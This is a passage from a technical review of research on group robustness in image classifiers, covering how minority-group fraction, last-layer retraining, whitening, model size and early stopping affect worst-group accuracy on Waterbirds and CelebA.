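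Much of the early gain on CelebA came from balancing the classes. The baseline, standard training on the original class-imbalanced data, scored 44.1%. Standard training with balanced classes scored 66.3%. Measured from 66.3%, the first 25% of worst-group data supplied about half of the gain.

### The disputed "free lunch"

LaBonte and colleagues found that correcting the last layer by retraining it does not always require collecting better-balanced data. They trained networks on 95% of the training data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, a random sample with the same group imbalance. They sampled all classes equally often in both stages and used no group labels.

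| Dataset | WGA, standard training on all data | WGA, last layer refitted on held-out 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 72.4 ± 3.5 |
| CelebA | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 74.1 ± 2.1 |
| CivilComments | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |

They called this a "free lunch", because worst-group accuracy improved on some datasets without extra data or labels. They had no explanation for it.

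Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training images in a class converge on a single point. Majority images would determine where that point lies, which could bias the last layer. Held-out images would not collapse, so refitting the last layer on them might find a fairer boundary.

Their measurements did not support this idea. The spread of features within each class, relative to the distance between classes, did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layers also did not come close to the maximum-margin boundary that the hypothesis required, even after ten times the usual number of steps.

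They then varied the group balance of both stages independently, using ratios from 0.05 to 1 (minority fractions from 4.8% to 50%). For a fair comparison, they also trained the networks without a second stage on the held-out data. Retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the second set was better balanced than the first, and reduced it when the second set was less balanced.

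There are at most 224 Waterbirds images, so holding out a fifth for retraining would give a set of about 45, with roughly one from each minority group at the lowest ratio. The CelebA part largely lacks a link between gender and hair colour.

The balance of the first training set still seems to have affected worst-group accuracy after retraining. For each retraining ratio, Hill and colleagues correlated worst-group accuracy after retraining with that of standard training, and on Waterbirds the coefficients ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. The retraining ratio was fixed in each comparison, so it can't explain these correlations. However, a correlation doesn't show how large the first training set's effect was, and each coefficient rests on only five first-stage ratios.

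Hill and colleagues attribute the "free lunch" to a weak baseline. Training the whole network for a long time while sampling the rarer class more often can harm worst-group accuracy, as it did on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting only the last layer avoids this harm. Without class balancing, retraining on equally imbalanced data either made no clear difference or worsened results on all four datasets.

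Earlier results on CelebA fit this explanation well. Standard training, after deleting images to make the classes equal in size, gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, the same as "free lunch" retraining. Retraining had recovered the accuracy of a better class-balancing method, with no sign of further benefit.

The explanation also covers methods that appear to work without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refitted the last layer with more weight on images that the original network classified poorly. If p is the probability that the network gave the correct label and β is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, an image's weight is proportional to:

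$$\beta\,e^{-\gamma p}$$

With γ = 4, an image whose correct label received a probability of 10% counts 30 times as much as an image in the same class whose correct label received 95%. Minority images tend to have low probabilities, so this formula raises their effective fraction without identifying them. With γ = 0, only the class balancing remains.

Better balance explains most of these gains, but the choice of images may matter too. Hill and colleagues suggest that DFR is probably an upper limit for retraining methods without group labels. But Ghaznavi and colleagues' method exceeded DFR by 3 points on Waterbirds and 8 on CelebA when the network had trained without minority images, though these results appear to come from single runs.

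### Whitening the features

Rescaling the features, like changing the group balance, can change how a last layer weighs them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rescaled the features and kept the data the same. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's frozen features, much like a retrained last layer.

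Such classifiers usually have a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. Suppose that the features vary along uncorrelated directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and that v_k is the change in the classifier's score for a change of one standard deviation along direction k. The penalty is then proportional to:

$$\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, it can have the same effect on the score with only a twenty-fifth of the penalty. If differences in background account for much of the variance, the penalty therefore favours relying on the background. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling every direction to a variance of one, so the penalty becomes the sum of the v_k².

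Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with the same probe without preprocessing. It also improved accuracy statistically significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI, perhaps because balanced retraining had already reduced reliance on high-variance features on those datasets.

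These gains required no change in the minority fraction, so Hill and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if read strictly to mean that only better balance helps. With the same features and the same imbalanced data, worst-group accuracy can vary considerably with the penalty.

A theorem from the same work shows how the minority fraction still matters after whitening. It concerns artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. Both informative features have noise variance σ² relative to their signal. From the limiting weights in the theorem, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, divided by the core feature's, is:

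$$\frac{(1-2m)\,\sigma^2}{4m(1-m)+\sigma^2}$$

With σ² = 0.01, this ratio is 2% at a minority fraction m of 10%, 4.5% at 5%, 20% at 1% and 71% at 0.1%. The ratio no longer depends on the original scale of the spurious feature, but it still depends on m. In this model, reliance on the spurious feature grows smoothly as minority examples become rarer, with most of the growth below 1%.

Whitening helps only if the spurious feature is among those with high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI may not have high variance, and that they may also be useful for the task. With one other retraining method, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

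## Do larger models do better or worse when minority examples are rare?

Larger models did worse when training reweighted the rare groups and the extra size mainly helped the models memorize images. But larger pretrained networks have usually matched or beaten smaller ones. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments that didn't vary the minority fraction. The clearest experiment that varied both model size and minority fraction is a simulation.

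### Where extra size lowered accuracy

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting to train models of many sizes on the original CelebA and Waterbirds datasets. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10, a small image network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width, so the widest network had roughly 9,000 times as many weights as the narrowest.

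For Waterbirds they left the image network alone and enlarged only the classifier on top of it. A frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 turned each image x into features φ(x). A random matrix W with m rows then produced m new features:

$$h(x)=\max\big(0,\;W\varphi(x)\big)$$

The experiment trained only a linear classifier on h(x), with the number of random features, m, between 1 and 10,000. A larger m gives the classifier more ways to memorize images but adds no information about birds, because every random feature is computed from the same ResNet-18 output.

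| Reweighted training | Best small model | Its WGA in training | Its WGA in testing | Test WGA of models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6 | 74.4 | Under 40 |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 82.3 | 73.4 | 57.6 at best |

Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, so anyone who chose a model by its average accuracy would have picked one that did badly on the worst group. The large models did worst on blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, the smallest group in each dataset, even though they had classified every training image from those groups correctly.

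Under standard training in the same set-ups, worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds at every model size, while average accuracy peaked at 95.4% and 95.8% in large models. Small models therefore did better only with reweighting. On Waterbirds, the best large reweighted model was within about 2 points of standard training, as expected if weights stop mattering once a model fits every example.

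A strong penalty on large weights restored much of the benefit of reweighting in large models, but it also stopped them from fitting all the training data and lowered their average accuracy. With a penalty of 0.1, small models were still the best on CelebA, but larger ones did better on Waterbirds over the sizes tested. The number of parameters alone is evidently a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, because the harm came from the ability to fit every exception, which depends on the penalty as well as the size.

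### Crossing size with minority fraction in a simulation

To find out when larger models do worse, Sagawa and colleagues trained random-feature classifiers of many sizes on 3,000 artificial examples, again with reweighting. Each example has 100 core values, centred on its label (+1 or −1) with noise variance 100, and 100 spurious values, centred on its spurious attribute with variance 1.

The average of the 100 core values has a noise variance of 1, so it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. The average of the spurious values has a variance of 0.01 and almost never has the wrong sign. The best classifier that uses only the core values would therefore reach a worst-group accuracy of 84% at any minority fraction.

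At a minority fraction of 10%, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% (an error of 28.5%), and very large models levelled off at about 45%. At 50%, large models beat every small one. The curves for small and large models must therefore cross somewhere between 10% and 50%.

These results also give a minimum for the difference in slope. Let S(m) be the worst-group accuracy of the best small model at minority fraction m, and L(m) that of a large model. The large model's fall between 50% and 10%, minus the small model's, is:

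$$\big[L(50\%)-L(10\%)\big]-\big[S(50\%)-S(10\%)\big]=\big[L(50\%)-S(50\%)\big]+\big[S(10\%)-L(10\%)\big]$$

The first bracket on the right is positive and the second is about 26 points, so large models lost at least about 26 points more than small ones as the minority shrank. In this simulation, model size changed the slope of the dose-response curve, not just its height.

The simplified memorization argument, with the same core noise and a noiseless spurious feature, gave a similar worst-group accuracy for large models, 42% at a minority fraction of 10%. By the same calculation, a large model would need a minority fraction of about 30% to match the 71.5% that the best small model reached at 10%.

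A low minority fraction was not enough to make size harmful. When the researchers replaced the spurious values with noise centred on zero, a large model achieved the best worst-group accuracy even with a 10% minority. They then varied how informative the spurious values were, using the ratio of the two noise variances:

$$r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spurious}}^2}$$

The main simulation has r = 100. Small models did better than large ones only when r was sufficiently large, and never when it was below 1. If the spurious feature is the noisier one, a model that relies on it has to memorize majority examples too, so the shortcut does little to reduce memorization.

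Because the total stayed at 3,000 examples, the simulation can't separate the effect of the number of minority examples from that of their fraction. It also gives little evidence about how model size changes the curve under standard training. At a 10% minority fraction, worst-group accuracy under standard training was below 52% for every size. The best average accuracy was 91.0%, barely above the 90% that a classifier would get from the spurious attribute alone.

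### Larger networks under standard training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested standard training on a wider range of networks. They varied the depth of ResNet and VGG networks and the width of ResNet-18 and MobileNet. The image tasks were Waterbirds, predicting blond hair in CelebA, and predicting lipstick in CelebA, where earrings are a misleading cue. They repeated the ResNet experiments with random starting weights.

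They trained most of the image networks for 100 passes through the data, until training accuracy was close to 100%, and averaged test error over the last ten passes. They also reshuffled the images among the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions the same, to see whether the trends held.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
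| Pretrained | WGA rose with size | Little change | Little change |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for the pretrained ResNet-152 than for the pretrained ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the smaller network's error. If the smaller network's error were 60%, the larger one's would be 42% on the first reading and 49% on the second.

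The difference between the two rows suggests that the extra parameters themselves did not help on Waterbirds. A larger network has more capacity even when it starts from random weights, but a larger pretrained one may also have learned better features from ImageNet, where larger ResNets are more accurate.

Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with standard training. Worst-group error fell as the number of features grew, then stayed near 50% beyond 1,000 features. This agrees with the poor results Sagawa and colleagues found for standard training, and again there was no sign that larger models did worse.

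### Why class balance matters for size

LaBonte and colleagues reached a more conditional result in 2024 by fine-tuning six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. They trained each size with three random seeds, with and without balancing the classes, and did not use early stopping.

With a suitable way of balancing the classes, larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This held even among networks that already fitted every training image. Across the image and text datasets, the gains were up to 12 points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell as models grew, with the largest declines on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments. Average accuracy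 rose with model size in both cases.

Class-balanced subsetting suited CelebA, while *mixture balancing* suited Waterbirds. Mixture balancing deletes only some of the larger class and then samples both classes equally often. The best version kept two landbirds for every waterbird. This leaves about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as subsetting would, at the same minority fraction.

Zhang's thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (2025), reports that with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. Zhang also reports that scaling without balancing can reduce worst-group accuracy by more than 10%. Zhang worked on the 2024 experiments, and the thesis draws together their results, so it adds detail but is not an independent replication.

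Going from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters is 4.7 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.5 points on average. Ghaznavi and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 5 to 10 points on Waterbirds each time the minority fraction halved between 20% and 1%. The set-ups differ, but as a rough comparison, one halving of the minority fraction could cancel the gain from two to four doublings of network size.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the pretrained ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes greatly increased the benefit of size, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones. ConvNeXt-V2 networks improved with size on CelebA, so the architecture or its pretraining also affects the trend.

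### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of growth under different training objectives.

| Experiment | Objective | Starting weights | What grew | Effect of size on WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Reweighting | Random | Width of the whole network | Large fall |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Reweighting | Frozen, pretrained | Number of random features | Fall once models fit all data |
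| Sagawa and colleagues, both datasets | Standard | As above | As above | Poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | Random | Depth or width | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | Pretrained | Depth or width | Rise on Waterbirds, little change on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues, ConvNeXt-V2 | Class-balanced | Pretrained | Depth and width | Rise on both with suitable balancing |

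The training objective accounts for the biggest difference. Reweighting gives small models an advantage that large models can lose by memorizing the rare examples. Standard training never provides that advantage. The 2020 paper found that wider networks do worse under reweighting, although LaBonte and colleagues mistakenly describe the decline as occurring under standard training without class balancing.

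The range of model sizes tested also matters. The narrowest ResNet-10 could not fit all its training data, but the widest could. Nearly all of Pham and colleagues' image networks were large enough to fit theirs, so comparing them could not show a drop in worst-group accuracy that occurs when models first become able to memorize all their training data.

Pretraining probably matters because it makes the core feature easier to use. In the rough count of memorized examples, making the core feature less noisy lowered the minority fraction below which a model relies on the spurious feature from 16% to 2%. The minority fraction in Waterbirds is 5%, which lies between these thresholds. A network with better bird features could therefore rely less on the background, even with the same training data.

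Pretrained ResNet-50 networks fit this explanation. In the simulation, size was harmful when the spurious feature was far more informative. That does not seem to be true for these networks, which recognized birds without scenery about as well as scenery without birds. But pretraining alone does not prevent this harm, since the random-feature models on Waterbirds also started from pretrained features and still did worse once they fitted all the data.

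The stopping rule explains little of the disagreement, because all three research teams trained for a long time and none stopped early. The lack of early stopping does limit how far the results apply. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tuned the penalty and the length of training, and their reweighted networks scored 14 points above the best small model in the 2020 experiment, although the networks also differed in other ways.

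Two studies still disagree about whether larger pretrained networks help when the classes aren't balanced. Pham and colleagues found a clear benefit on Waterbirds, while LaBonte and colleagues found a neutral or negative trend in their own experiments. The studies used different optimizers and learning rates, and each kept its settings the same across model sizes on a given dataset. Settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one, so tuning each size separately could change either trend.

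Theory is less informative about standard training than about reweighting. In the random-feature model of Bombari and Mondelli, the effective penalty on large weights depends on the number of features. The steep part of their curve moves with that penalty, so changing the model's size could shift it to higher or lower minority fractions, with little effect at fractions far from it. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss leaves some reliance on the spurious feature, so choosing a model by average performance would not remove that reliance.

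### Large pretrained networks in 2026

Experiments from 2026 include much larger networks, most of which do better on Waterbirds. Alavi trained six networks on a version of Waterbirds with a second misleading cue besides the background. Worst-group accuracy under standard training ranged from 54.7% to 85.4% and increased with scale and pretraining. The larger of two CLIP networks, which learn from pictures paired with text, scored highest, and the smaller scored 81.4%.

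Every network still used the shortcuts. With Alavi's correction method, the same two CLIP networks reached 98.8% and 99.3%, so even the largest lost about 14 points to the shortcuts under standard training. The six networks also differed in architecture, pretraining data and training settings, so size alone does not explain the full 31-point range.

CLIP can also classify pictures without any training on Waterbirds, by comparing them with written descriptions. Alavi found that the benefit of the larger network then depended heavily on the wording:

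| Wording of the descriptions | Smaller CLIP, WGA | Larger CLIP, WGA | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird species | 73.6 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| Plain class names | 46.3 | 74.3 | 28.0 |
| Habitats | 32.8 | 34.5 | 1.7 |

Both networks did badly when the descriptions mentioned habitats, and the larger one was hardly better. Neither was trained on Waterbirds, so the minority fraction in its training set can't explain their errors. They evidently learned to associate birds with scenery from the vast collection of pictures used in pretraining.

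*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) used training data with no minority examples and a method that reduces reliance on the background. From the smallest to the largest of three network sizes, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.0% for CLIP and from 92.4% to 95.6% for SigLIP 2, a similar model family. Most of the gain came between the smallest and middle sizes. Size made only a small difference, but the method had already dealt with much of the problem, so the result doesn't show how larger networks would do under standard training without minority examples.

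In *$A^2$* (2026), the largest network in these comparisons, a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.7% for a DINOv2 model with 21 million. Both were given only the centre of each picture, where the bird usually is. With random crops instead, the smaller model reached 32.4%. Centre cropping therefore raised its accuracy by 46 points, nearly three times the 16-point gain from using the larger model.

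### Has anyone varied both on real images?

None of these studies reports how worst-group accuracy changes with the minority fraction for each of several model sizes on Waterbirds or CelebA. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* comes closest. It compares five pretrained networks, from ResNet-18 to large DINOv2 and ConvNeXt models, and varies the minority fraction on Waterbirds from 5% to 50%. It trains only the last layer of each network.

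The experiment's curves are hard to use here because it has a different purpose. A weaker network trains on labelled images, then labels a second set. A stronger network trains on those labels, including the mistakes. The published curves show how much the stronger network improves on the weaker one, averaged over many pairs of networks.

When the weaker network had trained on balanced groups, the stronger one's advantage in worst-group accuracy grew as the minority fraction of the second set rose. When the weaker network had trained with a 5% minority, the stronger one did better if the second set also had a 5% minority, but its advantage shrank as that set became more balanced. The pattern depends on how well the two training sets match, so we can't infer from it how either network would respond to the minority fraction if it trained on correct labels.

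The choice of pairs also excludes some of the most relevant cases. The researchers kept only pairs in which the same network was more accurate at every minority fraction and amount of data they tested. This rule would exclude two networks whose curves crossed, as those of small and large models did in the simulation. On Waterbirds, it excluded one of the ten possible pairs, ResNet-18 and a CLIP network, whose order by average accuracy apparently changed with the training data.

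## Does early stopping change the curve?

At a minority fraction of 5%, early stopping can change worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the training method. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the data and 60.0% after 300. Group DRO gave 86.0% after one pass and 76.9% after 300. Rarer examples take longer to influence a network, so early stopping should also move the steep part of the standard curve to higher minority fractions. No published experiment seems to have measured this shift.

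### Majority first, minority later

A training example changes a network more when the network is more wrong about it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's pull on the network's output is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose that a network relies entirely on the background and gives probability q to the label that the background suggests. Each majority example then has a pull of 1 − q, and each minority example has a pull of q. At minority fraction m, the minority's share of the total pull is:

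$$\frac{mq}{mq+(1-m)(1-q)}$$

| Minority fraction | Share of the pull at q = 50% | At q = 95% | At q = 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 16% | 50% |

The minority's share reaches half when q equals 1 − m. The network must therefore be 95% confident in the background when the minority is 5% of the data, and 99% confident when it is 1%. If training stops before then, the network has learned mostly from the majority.

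Once minority examples have enough influence, the network can reduce their loss by using the core feature or by memorizing details of individual images. Both raise training accuracy, but only the core feature helps on new images.

The 2019 results suggest that the networks both memorized training images and learned something that carried over to test images. Between the first pass and the end of standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 93 points on the training images and by 53 points on the test images. On CelebA, where training lasted 50 passes, it rose by 86 points on the training images but only 16 on the test images, so memorization probably played a larger part there.

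### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with a much stronger penalty on large weights. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which kept the networks from fitting all the training images.

| Training | Waterbirds WGA, standard | Waterbirds WGA, group DRO | CelebA WGA, standard | CelebA WGA, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
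| Usual penalty, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Usual penalty, one pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

When a network fits every training image, the loss in every group is close to zero, so group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritize. A network that can't fit every image has to trade accuracy in some groups for accuracy in others. With the strong penalty, standard training reached only 36% training accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 97.5% and 93.4%.

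Group DRO gave no benefit on CelebA at convergence but a 63-point benefit after one pass through the training data. Curves of worst-group accuracy against minority-group fraction could therefore show a similarly large difference between the methods, or none, depending on when training stopped.

Even with the strong penalty, small groups overfitted more. Under group DRO on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so a group a quarter the size of another gets twice the addition. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

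### Collapse during long training

Methods that give rare images more weight can lose their advantage if training continues. In their 2024 experiments, LaBonte and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA for about three times the usual number of steps, without early stopping. They balanced the classes by upsampling, which draws images from the rarer class more often, or by upweighting, which multiplies the loss on those images.

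On CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed with both class-balancing methods and ended no higher than without class balancing. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. On Waterbirds, accuracy did not collapse with either method. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the minority group within the rarer class. On CelebA, that group is blond men. Upsampling shows the network each image of a blond person 5.7 times as often as each image of a person who is not blond. The corresponding ratio on Waterbirds is 3.3.

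In December 2025, Hill and colleagues reported the same kind of test with balanced groups, using ResNet-50 and three random seeds. Upsampling and upweighting again caused large falls on CelebA. On Waterbirds, only upweighting caused a fall, and it was mild.

Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the datasets. If a pass draws as many images as the dataset holds, group-balanced upsampling shows each blond man about 29 times per pass and each waterbird on land about 21 times, and researchers usually train for more passes on Waterbirds. The difference may also arise because pretrained networks already recognize birds well, so they need less memorization to fit the rare ones.

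Early stopping also limits how much of the majority a reweighted network sees. Idrissi and colleagues point out that after a few passes of balanced sampling, the network has seen all the minority images but only some of the majority, much as in subsampling. If N is the size of a majority group, the expected number of different images after k random draws from it is:

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right]$$

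For the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds, this means the model has seen 29% of the images after one pass and 97% after ten. Reweighting therefore resembles subsampling less as training continues.

### The opposite assumption in *Just Train Twice*

*Just Train Twice* stops training its first network early to make it more biased. The method runs standard training for a limited number of passes, collects the training images that the network misclassifies, and then trains a second network with those images repeated many times. It uses group labels only in the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% under standard training to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

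On Waterbirds, the method's second network did best when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when the first had trained for much less or much more. If the first network trains too long, it fits the minority images, so they no longer appear among its errors.

The reported group frequencies imply that, even at a good stopping time, about half of the errors were waterbirds on water, a majority group. The errors also included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a minority group. Leaving out the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, presumably because those images helped to balance the classes.

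Class balance mattered even more on CelebA, where repeating the errors changed it far more than it changed the minority fraction. Blond people made up 15% of the training set but roughly 85% of the errors. Among blond people, the share who were men rose from 5.7% in the training set to about 11% in the errors.

LaBonte and colleagues object that *Just Train Twice* assumes worst-group accuracy rises during training, whereas it fell in their class-balanced runs on CelebA. The two findings can both be true, because the method needs the first network to make mistakes on minority images in the training set, while the drop in accuracy was on test images. A network that memorizes the blond men in the training set improves on those images while getting worse on blond men in the test set.

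Whether early stopping helps or hurts also depends on how the training examples are weighted. In the 2019 experiments with standard training, test worst-group accuracy was higher at convergence than after one pass through the data. With upsampling or upweighting, rare images strongly influence training from the start, so test accuracy can peak early and then fall. The same can happen to the second network in *Just Train Twice*. Idrissi and colleagues found that the method lost an average of 9.9 points across four datasets without early stopping or a strong penalty.

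The spurious feature must also be easy enough for the first network to learn early. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with two versions of a four-class image dataset. Networks learned the spurious feature before the core feature in both versions, but they learned the spurious feature more slowly in one.

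| Method | WGA, fast spurious feature | WGA, slow spurious feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 21.9 ± 3.5 | 29.3 ± 1.4 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 63.5 ± 0.3 | 55.8 ± 1.1 |
| Group balancing with known groups | 64.4 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

With the fast feature, *Just Train Twice* did almost as well as balancing the known groups, but with the slow one it was 14 points behind. The other two methods did better on the slow version, so it was not harder overall. The likely problem is that the first network's errors identified the minority less accurately.

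### Choosing when to stop

Choosing when to stop training can give a network the benefit of extra minority examples. Researchers often save the network after every pass through the training data and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. This requires group labels for the validation images, many of which may come from the minority group.

A network trained at a minority fraction of 0% can still benefit from minority images if the validation set used to choose its stopping time contains them. In Waterbirds, about 600 of the roughly 1,200 validation images are minority images (birds on mismatched backgrounds), compared with 240 in the training set. CelebA has 182 blond men in its validation set and 1,387 in its training set.

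A validation set with the same small minority fraction as the training set would be a poor guide to when to stop training. At a minority fraction of 1%, a set of 1,200 Waterbirds images would have about three waterbirds on land, so accuracy on that group could change only in steps of about 33 points. *Just Train Twice* includes a related test that shrinks the usual validation sets but keeps their group proportions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, which has about seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set was enough to avoid such a drop.

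Choosing when to stop training by average validation accuracy requires no group labels, but on CelebA that average gives little weight to blond men. On Waterbirds, the minority groups together have half the weight unless researchers reweight the average to match the training set.

Idrissi and colleagues compared the two rules across all their settings and stopping times. The accuracies below are averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The numbers of passes are for the settings with the highest validation worst-group accuracy.

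| Method | Passes, Waterbirds | Passes, CelebA | WGA, chosen by worst group | WGA, chosen by average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 257 | 40 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 289 | 31 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting | 3 | 6 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling | 175 | 8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 6 | 15 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Standard training with the better selection rule beat every other method with the worse rule. Switching to the better rule raised standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than twice as much as switching to group DRO did. That gain comes from tuning the learning rate, batch size and penalty as well as the stopping time.

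The best stopping times fit the earlier pattern. On Waterbirds, they were 257 passes for standard training and three for reweighting. Subsampling's 175 passes also fit if each pass covers its balanced set once. That set has only 224 images, so 175 passes through it amount to about eight through the full dataset.

*Just Train Twice* also shows that worst-group accuracy depends on how the model is selected. When its method was tuned for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those for standard training tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training.

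Accuracy on the worse of the two classes may be a useful compromise, since it needs only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose among class-balancing methods, and it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. They did not use it to compare stopping times in that test.

### Do a few neurons memorize the minority?

Two studies from 2025 looked for memorization inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found the channels with the largest loss gradients for each group. A channel applies one learned filter across the whole image, and the paper calls it a neuron.

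Switching off up to three of these neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points in a minority group, but by at most 2.15 points in a majority group. The 11.96-point change corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

This contrast is not enough to show memorization. Before the change, training accuracy was about 97% in the majority groups but 48% for landbirds on water and 70% for waterbirds on land. A group with so many images that the network classifies with little certainty may be more sensitive to any disturbance. The network also had not yet fitted many of the images it was supposed to have memorized. Better evidence is that switching off the neurons consistently lowered minority accuracy on the training set but left it fairly stable on the test set.

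You et al. then fine-tuned networks to depend less on such neurons, by training each network to produce features similar to those of a copy without these neurons. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. Fine-tuning was ineffective after 30 passes of standard training but worked after 40, 50 or 60. The procedure also changed the loss function and added image augmentation, so the gains can't all be credited to reduced memorization.

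In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its prediction for a single CelebA image, while trying to preserve its predictions for other images. Changing the prediction took fewer removals for images of blond men than for images of other people. Removing the neurons identified for one blond man also improved test worst-group accuracy in about 75% of cases, which suggests that many of those neurons made predictions for other blond men less accurate.

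They then designed a form of dropout that confines memorization to known neurons. Dropout normally switches off random neurons during training. *FairDropout* divides one layer in two:

- All images use the shared neurons, which make up 20% of the layer in the CelebA experiment.
- Each image also gets its own fixed, random selection from the remaining neurons, and only these are switched off at test time.

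Details that help with only one image can be stored in the neurons selected for that image, while patterns common to many images can be stored in the shared neurons. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with all neurons on and at about 80% with only the shared neurons on. Both results came from the same trained network, so the difference did not come from a different stopping time. Switching off 80% of a layer also removes whatever else those neurons had learned, but the result suggests that limiting memorization can provide some of the benefit of early stopping.

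### Stopping time and minority fraction together

None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy at several stopping times for each of several minority fractions. Hill and colleagues came closest. They varied the group ratio in one experiment and tracked accuracy during training in another, but did not combine the two. There is no obvious example for Colored MNIST either, though one may exist because so many researchers have used the dataset.

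Existing curves can also confound the two variables, because a smaller training set gives fewer steps for the same number of passes. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiment, this would mostly affect the flat part of the Waterbirds curve.

The selection rule affects the shape as well. If A(m, t) is worst-group accuracy at minority fraction m after t steps, a fixed stopping time t₀ gives the curve A(m, t₀). Choosing the best time separately at each fraction instead gives:

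$$A_{\text{best}}(m)=\max_t A(m,t)$$

This curve is never below the fixed-time curve for the same runs, but the gap between them can vary with the minority fraction. If standard training needs more steps when minority examples are rarer, stopping at a fixed early step will reduce accuracy most at fractions where the network has not yet learned from the minority examples but would have with more training.
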